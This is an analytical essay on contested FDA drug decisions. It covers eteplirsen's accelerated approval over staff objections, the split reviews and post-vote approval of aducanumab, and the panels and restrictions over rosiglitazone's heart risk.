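For the week-180 comparisons, Sarepta had to use untreated samples from six boys in another trial, and the before and after biopsies came from different muscles. Unger thought this mattered because the amounts of dystrophin were so small. If the treated boys had started at 0.3% instead of zero, the gain would be a third smaller than it appeared.

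Everyone accepted that Study 301 was an adequate trial and that the drug raised dystrophin. They disagreed about whether a rise of about three parts in a thousand was "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", the legal test for accelerated approval.

### The panel's vote in April 2016

The neurology reviewers unanimously recommended refusal. The statisticians and clinical pharmacologists agreed, as did Unger and his superior, John Jenkins, who ran the Office of New Drugs. *Briefing Memorandum to the Committee*, which Dunn, Bastings and colleagues (2016) signed for the neurology division and Unger's office, presented the staff's case to the panel. At the April 25 meeting, Eric Bastings of the neurology division praised the families but told them that the data had to support valid scientific conclusions (RAPS, 2016).

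More than 50 members of the public registered to speak. Parents described sons who had improved, and one video showed a boy jumping easily into the seat of a minivan. In the formal tests, no boy improved consistently, and all of them had declined in physical function. Unger thought that many panel members were visibly moved and that several could not reconcile the testimony with the measurements.

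Janet Woodcock, director of the drug centre, also addressed the panel, which was unusual. She told members that the FDA puts great effort into avoiding the approval of a drug that does not work (a miss, in testing terms) and pays little attention to the opposite mistake, rejecting a drug that does work (a false alarm). In a fatal disease, she said, patients bear most of the harm from a false alarm.

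The panel voted 7 to 3 against ordinary approval, with three abstentions, and 8 to 5 against accelerated approval. According to BioWorld (2019), one member then said he had meant to vote yes on accelerated approval, which is why FDA memos give that vote as 7 to 6 against. The six in favor included the consumer representative and both patient representatives, so the other ten members voted 7 to 3 against.

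The second vote, which split 6 to 7, may be poor evidence of what the panel members thought about dystrophin. A member of the review team told Borio's board that the panel never properly discussed whether dystrophin could stand in for clinical benefit. Woodcock blamed the staff, who she thought had framed the issues badly and written confusing questions. She had wanted the panel to vote on ordinary approval before accelerated approval, but the staff had not agreed.

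The panel also voted before Study 301's biopsy results were ready. Those results might have swayed members in either direction, since they showed that the drug raises dystrophin, but only slightly.

### Why the centre director approved it

Woodcock told the board that she had leaned towards approving eteplirsen as early as 2014. On May 4, 2016, she told the reviewers that she intended to approve it, before she had read their draft reviews. Unger, Jenkins and others urged her to wait for the Study 301 data. On June 3 she wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days of receiving the data if they showed a "meaningful" increase. The data arrived on June 27 and were disappointing, so the FDA did not approve the drug within the four days. On July 14 she signed a memo approving it anyway.

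Woodcock began her decision memo by noting that nobody knows how little dystrophin is enough. Reviewers had pointed to about 10% of normal, but she thought this figure came from staining studies, which tend to give results about ten percentage points higher than Western blots. She also thought that many older blots could not distinguish between levels below 10%. In the published studies, she found patients with 3% to 10% of normal dystrophin in every class of severity. She concluded that amounts between zero and 10% probably matter, and that a small rise could bring a small benefit. Another six months or a year of walking would mean a lot to a boy, even if doctors still classified his disease as Duchenne.

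Perhaps her best evidence was a natural experiment. Some boys have mutations that let their cells skip a faulty stretch of the gene without any drug, and they keep walking for about two years longer than other boys with the disease. Researchers had suggested that traces of dystrophin explain this, but the support is thin. Staining showed traces in three of six such patients, and Western blots showed none in four.

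She also compared the boys' dystrophin levels at week 180 with their loss of points on a scale of movement ability, and found that boys with more dystrophin had declined less. Her memo lists usable figures for nine boys, setting aside two with no recorded change. The correlation across those nine is about 0.80. Without the two boys who had the most dystrophin, it falls to about 0.48, which could easily be chance in a group of seven. Those two shared a mutation type, so they might have done better for some other reason, though Woodcock argued against this.

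The rest of her case was about how much uncertainty the FDA should accept. The disease kills children, no other drug treated its cause, few people have it, and eteplirsen seemed fairly safe. She described the approval as the greatest flexibility possible within the law. Her memo doesn't mention Sarepta's finances, but she told Borio's board that the company "needed to be capitalized" and would otherwise lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and its other drugs. That may well have been true, but a company's need for money is not a ground for accelerated approval.

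### The reviewers' case against her

Unger replied that Woodcock had reversed the burden of proof. If nobody knows the threshold, the company has to show that its drug's effect is large enough, and she had offered no reliable data linking 0.3% of normal dystrophin to any benefit. He argued that, by her reasoning, it was hard to see what statistically significant rise would be too small to qualify. This seems to be his strongest point, because she never named a level that would have failed.

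After about three and a half years of treatment, the boys were getting worse at about the rate doctors would expect without the drug, and he thought this also counted against it.

The dose was another concern. In monkeys, exon skipping in thigh muscle was 0.5% at 5 mg per kilogram, 0.6% at 40 mg and 8.2% at 320 mg. Sarepta had tested only 30 and 50 mg per kilogram in boys, and neither dose had caused serious side effects. Unger asked whether it was ethical to approve a dose that was probably too low to treat a fatal disease. He compared it to approving penicillin at about a hundredth of the dose that cures.

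Unger did not think the required follow-up trial would correct the mistake if the drug turned out not to work. He wrote that the FDA had never managed to withdraw a drug over its maker's failure to verify a benefit after accelerated approval. He also warned that families might cut back on steroids, which do help, and that approval would look like a reward for political pressure. He had received 2,792 emails urging the FDA to approve the drug.

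He offered an alternative to refusing approval and waiting. Sarepta could randomise the boys in Study 301 to the existing dose or a much higher one, while supplying other patients through an expanded access programme and charging them its costs. Woodcock also wanted higher doses tested, but after approval.

### The appeal and the commissioner's ruling

On July 18 Unger took the dispute to the commissioner's office. The drug centre's own procedure was of little use to him because Woodcock, with whom he disagreed, would have ruled on the dispute. He told her that, as far as he knew, no centre director had before overruled a review team and a panel on whether a drug works.

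The agency's appeal board, which reviews only the decision-making process, found that Unger had been able to present his case, as he conceded, and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. Its chair, Borio, therefore advised the commissioner, Robert Califf, not to send the decision back.

The board was nevertheless troubled by how Woodcock had reached the decision. She had announced an outcome before the scientists finished their reviews, and Borio feared that this had chilled debate. Only three people commented on Woodcock's draft memo, and Unger told the board that he and the team had seen no point in criticising it. The board also noted that only Woodcock had reviewed the substance of Unger's objections, and it urged Califf to do so himself or convene independent experts. Writing for herself, Borio added that the data did not support accelerated approval.

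Unger and Borio both objected to Califf's draft ruling, according to *Exondys Approval* in Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation. In his final ruling of September 16, Califf deferred to Woodcock's "judgment and authority to make the decision", Lincoln Daily News reported. He found no sign that pressure from families or other outsiders had unduly influenced her, and he wrote that the flaws in eteplirsen's development should not set a broad precedent for rare diseases. The FDA approved the drug three days later. That November, Califf said that the FDA's hierarchy exists for a reason and that he did not want a political appointee interfering in drug approvals, according to Pink Sheet.

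That worry about commissioners is reasonable. But Unger's scientific argument never got an independent hearing, because the appeal board could not rule on the science and the commissioner chose not to.

### What later trials found

The FDA required Sarepta to run a new trial to confirm eteplirsen's benefit, RAPS reported. When the company sought approval for golodirsen, a sister drug that skips a different exon, Unger objected again. Peter Stein of the Office of New Drugs granted Sarepta's appeal but criticised its failure to run the eteplirsen trial on time, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*.

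Califf hoped that eteplirsen would not set a precedent, but the FDA has now given accelerated approval to four exon-skipping drugs based on small rises in dystrophin, according to *Microdystrophin Expression as a Surrogate Endpoint for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy Clinical Trials*. The average rises ranged from 0.28% of normal for eteplirsen to 5.3% for viltolarsen.

Study 301 eventually treated 79 boys for 96 weeks, and their dystrophin reached 0.63% of normal, according to *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy* (2026). The planned comparison group had other mutations, and their disease progressed too differently for a fair comparison. Researchers instead compared the treated boys with records of untreated patients and found that the treated boys' walking and breathing declined more slowly. This is weak evidence, because the FDA's reviewers had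 already distrusted this kind of comparison in 2016.

The better test is ESSENCE, a trial that compared two related drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, with a placebo in 225 boys aged six to thirteen (The Pharma Letter, *Confirmatory trial results return Sarepta to the doldrums*, 2025). After nine years, the trial missed its main goal, with a difference of 0.05 steps per second on a stair-climbing measure (Beaney, *Two of Sarepta's DMD drugs fail to meet primary endpoint*, 2025). Sarepta (2025) blamed the Covid-19 pandemic and said that a meaningful effect appeared once it excluded the affected data. The company is still seeking full approval, and its chief executive saw no risk of losing the existing one (Fierce Pharma, *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*).

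ESSENCE tested the reasoning behind eteplirsen's approval using other drugs, which had raised dystrophin about three times as much, and the result makes Woodcock's inference look weaker. A 2026 review, *Recalibrating Therapeutic Priorities for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, gives the inference more support. It estimates from longer-term data that restoring 1% to 10% of normal dystrophin preserves walking for 1.5 to 1.8 years, less than steroids do. With eteplirsen, dystrophin averaged less than 1% of normal.

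### Aducanumab's two trials

Aducanumab is a Biogen antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in patients at an early stage of the disease. The 3,285 patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 78 weeks. The main measure was an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, on which higher scores are worse.

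In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for futility, after an interim analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. It then analysed all the data collected before the announcement, when patients and doctors still did not know which treatment each patient was receiving. In EMERGE, scores worsened by 1.74 points in the placebo group and by 0.39 points less in the high-dose group, a 22% slower decline (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, the high-dose group worsened by 0.03 points more than the placebo group.

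Biogen had raised the high dose partway through the two trials for carriers of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's, so patients did not all get the same exposure to the drug. But the FDA's clinical reviewers judged that dosing explained only a small part of the gap between the trials' results. A few patients who declined unusually fast, about 1% of the total, explained a little more. Excluding them narrows the gap from 0.42 points to 0.33.

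### Clinical against statistical reviewers

The FDA's clinical reviewers thought the evidence supported full approval. They called EMERGE "exceptionally persuasive" on several measures and thought they understood ENGAGE well enough to set it aside. The statistical reviewers called ENGAGE a large, adequate trial that directly contradicted EMERGE, and did not think there was enough evidence that the drug was effective.

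*Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* (Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed defence of the clinical reviewers, based on the published documents. Its authors all worked for Pentara Corporation, a statistics consultancy that works on trials of this kind and so has a stake in how regulators read them. They also took part in the dispute, and the article's supplement includes two letters they had sent to the panel and the FDA. Their arguments are nonetheless specific enough to check.

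Dickson and colleagues' best point concerns EMERGE's three secondary measures. Testing many outcomes raises the odds of a significant result by chance, so Biogen had agreed an order of tests with the FDA in advance. The statistical reviewers thought that the low dose's failure on the main measure ended the sequence, so none of the later results counted. According to Dickson and colleagues, the protocol let testing of the high dose continue, which would make all three secondary results significant, with p-values of 0.049, 0.0097 and 0.0006. If they have described the protocol correctly, the statistical reviewers made a plain mistake that made EMERGE look weaker than it was.

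They went on to combine the four outcomes into a single test:

$$Z = \frac{\bar{z}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+\rho(k-1)}{k}}}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average test score across the outcomes, $k$ is the number of outcomes and $\rho$ is the average correlation between them. Strongly correlated outcomes each add less new information, so the combined result should be weaker. With $\rho = 0.3$, they obtained p-values of 0.0001 for EMERGE and 0.28 for ENGAGE. They also reported correlations of about 0.5 in earlier trials. Using that value raises EMERGE's p-value to about 0.0009, which is still strong evidence.

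Dickson and colleagues combined the two trials and got a p-value of 0.0003, compared with 0.0001 for EMERGE alone, and they took the small difference to show how little ENGAGE detracts. This is less convincing, because they chose the method after seeing the results, and an average can stay impressive when only one trial succeeds. The purpose of a second trial is to see whether the finding repeats, and on the main measure it did not. Dickson and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying the clinical reviewers went too far in claiming that ENGAGE did not detract from EMERGE.

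The two groups of reviewers also disagreed about amyloid. The statistical reviewers found no correlation between how much amyloid a patient lost and how the patient fared. The clinical reviewers found weak but significant correlations after adjusting for differences between patients at the start. Dickson and colleagues think it is more useful to compare whole treatment groups. Across nine groups in three trials, those that lost more amyloid generally declined less. The exception was ENGAGE's high-dose group, which lost a lot of amyloid but did no better than placebo on the main measure. This exception matters because it was one of only two high-dose groups in the large trials.

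Another worry was that patients could guess their treatment. Aducanumab often causes brain swelling or small bleeds that show up on scans, and a patient who has one may realise that the infusion isn't a placebo. When the analysts dropped all ratings made after such an event, the high dose's apparent benefit in EMERGE rose from 22% to 33%, whereas it should have fallen if this kind of bias had inflated it. The check is useful but imperfect, because it left only 172 of the 299 high-dose patients with a final rating, and dropping ratings because of a side effect of the drug undoes some of the protection that randomisation gives.

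Dickson and colleagues make a fairly good case that the statistical reviewers were too harsh on EMERGE, but they do not remove the main reason to doubt the drug, which is the results of ENGAGE.

### The joint briefing document

The FDA and Biogen produced one combined briefing document for the November 2020 aducanumab meeting instead of the usual two. It included the clinical and statistical reviews as appendices, and the statistical objections that Dickson and colleagues quote run from page 253 to page 342. The statistical review was still labeled "draft".

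A combined document from the agency and the company avoids repetition, and when the two agree on the facts, it can help members quickly see what is left to discuss. But members cannot easily tell which judgements come from the regulator and which from the company seeking approval. This matters most when the agency's staff are divided, because the shared main text can include only views the company also accepts, and the dissenting reviewers' views end up at the back.

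The eteplirsen panel had received a memo from the FDA staff alone. Billy Dunn, one of its four signers, later wrote the agency's summary memo on aducanumab, so the neurology staff already knew how to present an independent case to this panel.

Biogen had also worked closely with the agency before the meeting. The two agreed on the trial designs in 2015 and held three formal meetings about the data between June 2019 and February 2020. Such consultation is routine and often helpful, but panel members made pointed remarks about the relationship, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, and the consumer group Public Citizen asked the health department's inspector general to investigate.

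Ten of the eleven panel members found that the data did not adequately show that the drug worked, according to the Federation of American Scientists. One of the FDA's questions asked members to view EMERGE independently, but several who voted no said they could not ignore ENGAGE. Dickson and colleagues blame errors in the statistical review for some of the no votes. That may be partly right, but members could see without the review that one of two identical trials had failed.

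### Changing the question after the vote

The panel had judged whether aducanumab slows patients' decline. In June 2021 the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval on a different basis, its removal of amyloid plaques, which the agency considered reasonably likely to predict benefit. The FDA did not go back to the panel.

Formally, the approval does not contradict the vote, because accelerated approval does not require proof of a clinical benefit. The FDA can also choose the legal route that fits the evidence, and a company should not lose an approval it qualifies for because the agency asked its advisers the wrong question.

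Whether losing amyloid predicts slower decline is a scientific question that the panel was well placed to answer. Several members had already raised it, repeating the statistical reviewers' finding that changes in amyloid did not track changes in patients' condition. The clinical reviewers had a reply, but the FDA never asked the panel to consider amyloid loss as a basis for approval. An agency that changes the question after a vote can treat the vote as irrelevant even when much of the reasoning behind it still applies.

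Review documents the FDA released after the approval show that staff put considerable effort into disputing the panel's conclusions, Pink Sheet reported. Among other things, they cited results from two experimental amyloid-clearing drugs, donanemab and BAN2401. A second meeting would have let independent experts publicly examine this new support for the amyloid argument.

Some committee members resigned in protest. The Federation of American Scientists loosely puts the number at a third of the committee. According to Forrest and colleagues, a congressional inquiry later called the review process "atypical" and "substantially abbreviated", and criticised inappropriate collaboration between the FDA and Biogen. Biogen withdrew aducanumab from the market in 2024, before any confirmatory trial had reported results, so the disagreement between EMERGE and ENGAGE will probably never be resolved.

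BAN2401, now called lecanemab, later succeeded in a large trial. This makes the FDA's view of amyloid look better than it did in 2021 and counts somewhat in favour of the clinical reviewers. It is not evidence that aducanumab worked, since ENGAGE's high-dose patients also lost amyloid.

### Overruling a united staff and a divided one

To approve eteplirsen, Woodcock had to go against every review discipline and the advisory panel. She learned little from the panel's vote, because its members had read the staff's objections and a narrow majority agreed with them. She needed a reason to reject an argument her own scientists had made in detail, and in her memo she at least tried to give one. Readers can compare it with Unger's memo and decide who was right.

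The panel had more to contribute on aducanumab because the staff could not agree on whether EMERGE outweighed ENGAGE. It sided overwhelmingly with the statistical reviewers, although the briefing document had given the reviewers' view less prominence. An official with the support of half the staff can describe an approval as following the clinical review, which makes it easier to depart from a panel than it was for Woodcock with eteplirsen. Yet an outside opinion should count most when the staff are split.

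The FDA had time to consult the panel again in both cases. Nearly five months passed between the eteplirsen vote and the approval, during which the Study 301 biopsies arrived and Borio's board suggested convening independent experts. For aducanumab, the gap was seven months.

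## Rosiglitazone: staff and panel divided over a heart risk

The dispute over rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, was about whether it caused heart attacks, while those over eteplirsen and aducanumab were about whether new drugs worked. Rosiglitazone had been on the market for eight years when the dispute began. The FDA took the question to panels in 2007, 2010 and 2013, and its own scientists disagreed each time.

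Rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes by making the body more sensitive to insulin. The FDA approved it in 1999 based on small, short trials that mainly measured blood sugar, as Nissen (2013) recalled in *Rosiglitazone*. Its maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sold $3.2 billion worth in 2006, according to AJMC, a managed-care journal. Most patients who stopped taking rosiglitazone had a close substitute in pioglitazone, the only other drug of its class then sold in the United States.

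### The meta-analysis and the RECORD trial

In May 2007 Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 42 trials with 27,847 patients. According to *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012), the analysis was possible only because GSK had been obliged to put its recent trials on a website.

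Patients on rosiglitazone had 86 heart attacks, compared with 72 in the comparison groups. The odds ratio was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), so the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug. This increase is larger than the difference in raw counts because the method compares patients within each trial before pooling the results. There were 39 deaths from cardiovascular causes on rosiglitazone and 22 in the comparison groups. The odds ratio for these deaths was 1.64, but the confidence interval of 0.98 to 2.74 narrowly includes 1, which would mean no effect.

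The analysis had weaknesses. The trials were mostly short, and their investigators had neither set out to count heart attacks nor checked each one in a standard way. *The Landscape of Glucose-Lowering Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes* adds that the absolute increase in risk was only about 0.2% and that the analysis left out trials with no events (four for heart attacks, 19 for deaths). When other researchers applied different statistical corrections, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant, according to *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*. The FDA and GSK had run their own meta-analyses and got similar results, but they used much of the same data, so they were not fully independent confirmation.

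The rival evidence came from RECORD, a heart safety trial that GSK had promised European regulators when they approved the drug in 2000. It randomly assigned 4,447 patients to rosiglitazone plus one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea, or to both older drugs. After an average of 5.5 years, the hazard ratio for hospitalisation or death from cardiovascular causes was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), so the groups did equally well on the main measure. For heart attacks alone it was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. Heart failure, a side effect doctors already knew about, was about twice as common on rosiglitazone.

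The two sources conflict less over heart attacks than the dispute suggests. RECORD's interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase. An average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate yields a ratio of about 1.29, with an interval of roughly 1.01 to 1.64. This is crude because the trials used different comparison drugs, but it suggests that a modest risk was still quite plausible after RECORD.

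RECORD and the meta-analysis do conflict on cardiovascular death. The ratio was 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) in RECORD and 1.64 in the meta-analysis, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time.

RECORD's main defect was that patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A doctor's opinion of the drug might affect whether they reported a patient's chest pain as a possible heart attack. Deaths are much harder to miss or dispute, so the mortality result is the most trustworthy part of the trial.

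### The 2007 panel

The FDA's diabetes and drug-safety panels met jointly in July 2007, when only interim results from RECORD were available. They voted 20–3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of ischaemic heart problems, such as heart attacks, and then voted 22–1 to keep it on sale.

A member could consistently vote yes to both questions by judging that the drug's benefits outweighed a real risk, though one of the three who saw no proven risk said he was puzzled that anyone could do so. Members also attached many qualifications to the first vote. The first question did not specify whether the comparison was with placebo or other diabetes drugs. When members asked, an FDA official said the agency had not explicitly considered this and discouraged them from changing the wording. Several said they would have preferred "suggests" to "supports".

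The 22–1 vote is even harder to interpret because the 22 members wanted different things. Some wanted only a warning in the text of the label, others wanted a boxed warning, and a few wanted every patient in a registry. The one member who voted against, a consumer advocate, argued that millions of people would be taking the drug for life and that the trials under way might never settle the question.

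FDA safety reviewers later criticized the panel's reasoning, saying nobody had shown what the benefits of rosiglitazone were, ABC News reported in 2010. They had a good point, because pioglitazone also lowers blood sugar. The case for keeping rosiglitazone had to be that some patients needed a second option. One diabetes specialist on the panel made that case by asking what doctors would do if the FDA removed rosiglitazone on borderline data and then found within a year or two that pioglitazone caused bladder cancer. By September 2010 the FDA was investigating a signal of bladder cancer with pioglitazone.

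### Two offices with opposite recommendations

The staff disagreement was between two offices. The Office of New Drugs decides on approvals and remains responsible for drugs once they are on sale. The Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology (the safety office) looks for harm in patients already taking them.

After the 2007 panel, the Office of New Drugs concluded that the evidence did not justify withdrawing the drug, and recommended a stronger label and a new trial. In October 2007 the safety office recommended withdrawal. It accepted that harm had not been definitively proven, but argued that the danger was serious enough, and faced by enough patients, to outweigh the uncertainty.

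So the two offices largely agreed about how good the evidence was but disagreed about what the FDA should do with it. More analysis of the same trials was unlikely to settle the disagreement. Woodcock, who already ran the drug centre, kept rosiglitazone on sale, and in November 2007 the FDA added the heart risk to the drug's boxed warning. The agency also required GSK to run a trial, TIDE, comparing rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone.

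Neither office changed its view over the next three years. In October 2009 the safety office's director again urged removal in a memo quoted by Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog. In February 2010 the Senate Finance Committee published a similar recommendation from two FDA reviewers, according to *Au Revoir, Avandia?* (Walker and Childs, 2010). Jenkins, representing the Office of New Drugs, opposed any new restrictions, according to RPM Report's *Regulating in Real Time*.

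Pouwels and van Grootheest note a proposal to have a separate body with its own authority monitor marketed drugs. They point out that if the safety office had held that authority, rosiglitazone would have left the US market in 2007. Whether this counts for or against the proposal depends on how one interprets the later evidence.

### The 2010 panel and its four options

By July 2010 the FDA had RECORD's final results, an updated meta-analysis of 52 trials and a study of elderly Medicare patients that compared the two drugs in ordinary use. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA panel says Avandia should stay, but with restrictions* (2010) reported that panel members sat through 18 presentations and about 500 slides, and that several were frustrated by the lack of clear-cut data.

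The 33-member panel voted 18–6 that rosiglitazone raised significant concern about ischaemic heart problems compared with diabetes drugs outside its class, and 21–3 that it did compared with pioglitazone. Nine members took neither side in each vote. Only seven members saw a significant concern about deaths relative to pioglitazone.

The FDA then asked the members to choose from a range of options. Three voted for no change, seven for a stronger label, ten for a stronger label plus limits on access, and twelve for withdrawal. No option had a majority of the 32 votes.

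The reported result depended on who was reporting it. GSK announced in its *GlaxoSmithKline statement in response to FDA Advisory Committees’ vote* that the panel had voted to let Avandia stay on the market. Harris (2010), in *F.D.A. Panel Votes to Restrict Avandia*, told readers of the New York Times that the panel wanted the drug withdrawn or its sales severely restricted. BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010) saw three almost equal groups and no clear guidance. All of them were right about the numbers:

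| How the options are grouped | Votes |
|---|---|
| Keep on sale, or withdraw | 20 to 12 |
| Restrict or withdraw, or do less than that | 22 to 10 |
| Do something new, or leave things alone | 29 to 3 |
| Mild, moderate or extreme action | 10, 10 and 12 |
| Most popular single option | Withdrawal, with 12 of 32 |

The median vote is a better summary of a result like this. When the 32 votes are ordered from least to most restrictive, votes 1 to 3 are for no change, 4 to 10 for a new label, 11 to 20 for restriction and 21 to 32 for withdrawal. The two middle votes, the 16th and 17th, are both for restriction.

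If each member preferred options closer to their own first choice, restriction, the middle position, would beat every alternative in a one-on-one vote, although fewer than a third of the members made it their first choice. It would beat withdrawal 20–12, because everyone who wanted something milder than withdrawal would choose restriction. It would beat a new label 22–10. Against no change it would get at least 22 votes, with the exact number depending on the seven members who wanted a new label.

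The assumption could be wrong. A member who wanted withdrawal might prefer a plain warning to a restriction, thinking that limits on access never work in practice and would only burden patients. The ballot didn't record second choices, so nobody can check. Ranking the four options would have taken members a few minutes and removed most of the doubt.

Such a vote is also hard to classify in a count of how often the FDA agrees with its panels. The FDA followed the panel if the verdict was to keep the drug on sale, but overruled it if the verdict was the option with the most votes.

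Support for the drug fell between the 22–1 vote in 2007 and the 20–12 vote in 2010, but perhaps by less than the counts suggest. Pink Sheet's *Revenge Of The "Brain-Dead Kangaroos"* found that many members who had sat in 2007 took a harder line in 2010. However, the 2007 ballot had no option for restriction, so members who wanted tight limits could only vote to keep the drug, and some of them may have chosen withdrawal in 2010.

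Pouwels and van Grootheest think the evidence was about as uncertain in 2010 as in 2007, but that by 2010 regulators could no longer put off the decision by waiting for RECORD.

### Woodcock's memorandum and the European decision

On September 23, 2010, the FDA kept rosiglitazone on the market but severely restricted its use. New patients could have the drug only if other medicines had failed to control their blood sugar and they had decided with their doctor not to take pioglitazone. Existing users could continue once they acknowledged the risk. Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010) described Woodcock's decision as a compromise between her two offices.

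Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve* summarised her 12-page memorandum. She wrote that the evidence of heart risk was "not robust or consistent", but that different kinds of data had produced several signals and no reliable evidence refuted them. She therefore wanted to restrict access until there was better evidence of safety. This put the burden of proof on the drug's maker. Unger later complained that she had failed to do the same for eteplirsen.

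She gave three reasons for not withdrawing the drug. The size of the risk, and even its existence, was still uncertain. Some patients could not take pioglitazone or had a reason to avoid it, such as past bladder cancer. And some current users, knowing the risk, might want to stay on a drug that was working for them. In *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone* (2010), FDA leaders Woodcock, Sharfstein and Hamburg wrote that they had also rejected the milder option of a new label because doctors do not always read new warnings.

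The memorandum also required GSK to pay for independent experts to re-examine RECORD's patient records and reclassify the events, a process called re-adjudication. The FDA stopped TIDE, the trial against pioglitazone, although the panel had voted 19–11 to continue it, according to the Endocrine Society's *Joint Statement for Health Care Providers*. The agency's leaders reasoned that investigators would have to warn volunteers that rosiglitazone might well be the more dangerous drug, and that few patients could get it outside the trial anyway. The ethical argument is strong, but the decision also ended the one study that could have answered the concern on which the panel's vote was most lopsided.

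The European Medicines Agency recommended suspending the drug on the same day. Margaret Hamburg, the FDA commissioner, said the two agencies substantially agreed about the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA to limit access to diabetes drug Avandia* (2010) explained that European regulators could not require patients to acknowledge a drug's dangers. The regulators had also seen a study suggesting that doctors were still giving rosiglitazone to patients whose heart conditions ruled it out, so they doubted further limits would work.

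Pouwels and van Grootheest argue that the agencies differed in more than their powers. The FDA's decision implied that some group of patients would gain more than they risked, whereas the European agency could not identify one. Their argument seems right. The European agency's position had also changed considerably. In late 2007 it dropped its ban on combining the drug with insulin, just as the FDA was warning against it, and in March 2010 it had concluded that the licence should be renewed.

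### The re-adjudication and the 2013 panel

Under the final terms of the US programme, patients could get rosiglitazone only by mail from certified pharmacies after November 18, 2011. Most of the decline in its use came before the access limits took effect. FDA's *Updated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) to Restrict Access* (2011) estimated that the number of patients filling prescriptions fell from 235,500 in January 2010 to about 119,000 in October 2010.

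The Duke Clinical Research Institute re-adjudicated RECORD and confirmed its original result. GSK put a summary on its website in October 2012, but few people noticed until the following May, according to *Report on the RECORD Trial Released* (Husten, 2013). The FDA called a third panel for June 5 and 6, 2013.

The staff were divided again. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, had argued that the agency would never have accepted RECORD's design if it had seen the plan in advance. He now objected to the data and to the choice of Duke. His managers, including Unger, responded in a memo, quoted on the New England Journal of Medicine's blog, that nobody had assigned or requested his reviews. Journal Watch (2013) reported that Nissen, from outside the agency, accused the FDA of stacking the panel and said it had refused his request to present an independent analysis, offering him a five-minute statement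 instead.

The 26 members again had four options. One voted to withdraw the drug, five to keep the restrictions, 13 to modify them and seven to remove them, according to NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel Backs Looser Restrictions on Avandia* (2013). Of the 13 who voted to modify the restrictions, 12 wanted to ease them, BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013) reported, so 19 of the 26 favoured loosening, a much clearer verdict than in 2010. No member thought that RECORD completely ruled out a risk, because patients and doctors had known which treatment was being given. Pink Sheet's *Avandia Review Endorsement Aided By Good Data, Cultural Shift On Safety* reported that the mortality data had persuaded the panel.

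The FDA lifted the restrictions on prescribing and dispensing on November 25, 2013, and replaced them with training for prescribers. In a poll, the reviewers who had taken part in the June meeting favoured ending the programme altogether, but the leaders of three offices preferred to keep the training, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Polled Review Staff On Avandia REMS Changes* (2013). The agency ended the rest of the programme in December 2015 (FDA, 2015), by which time few doctors were prescribing the drug.

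### Was the cautious side wrong?

The case against the safety officers is that they urged the FDA to withdraw rosiglitazone for causing heart attacks, but in 2013 the agency announced that the trial data did not show an increased risk. According to AJMC, the FDA had restricted the drug in 2010 under pressure from outside researchers.

The re-adjudication re-examined a trial whose main result the FDA already had in 2010. It added no patients, but it changed how far the agency trusted that result. Distrusting it in 2010 was reasonable, because investigators who knew each patient's treatment had decided which events to report. Restricting the drug while someone checked was also sensible. A fairer criticism is that the agency waited too long to order the check. FDA's *Ongoing review of Avandia (rosiglitazone) and cardiovascular safety* (2010) shows that the agency received the RECORD data in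 August 2009, 13 months before it ordered the check. An earlier order could have shortened the restrictions by about a year.

The later evidence also answered only part of the question. RECORD compared rosiglitazone with metformin and a sulfonylurea, and the FDA limited its 2013 finding to that comparison. The finding weakens the concern that the 2010 panel endorsed 18–6, but it does little to address the one the panel endorsed 21–3, that rosiglitazone was riskier than pioglitazone. The TIDE trial would have tested that, but the FDA had stopped it. RECORD also doesn't answer the safety reviewers' complaint that nobody had identified a unique benefit of rosiglitazone, since finding no extra harm does not show a benefit.

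A decision to restrict a drug can therefore remove the evidence that would have shown whether the decision was right. The restriction can also be mistaken for evidence of danger. Counts of later safety actions, like the one Eadie and colleagues made for disputed drugs, would treat the 2010 restriction as a sign of danger and make no correction for its easing in 2013.

On balance, the evidence weighs slightly against the safety office's recommendation to withdraw the drug. The increase in deaths that made the 2007 meta-analysis so alarming did not hold up, but a modest increase in heart attacks remains possible. Woodcock's compromise looks better because it kept the drug available to patients who had run out of alternatives, and the FDA could undo it when the evidence improved, although the drug's market never recovered. If the three years of restriction were needless, how serious a mistake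 that was depends on how one weighs restricting a safe drug against failing to restrict a harmful one.

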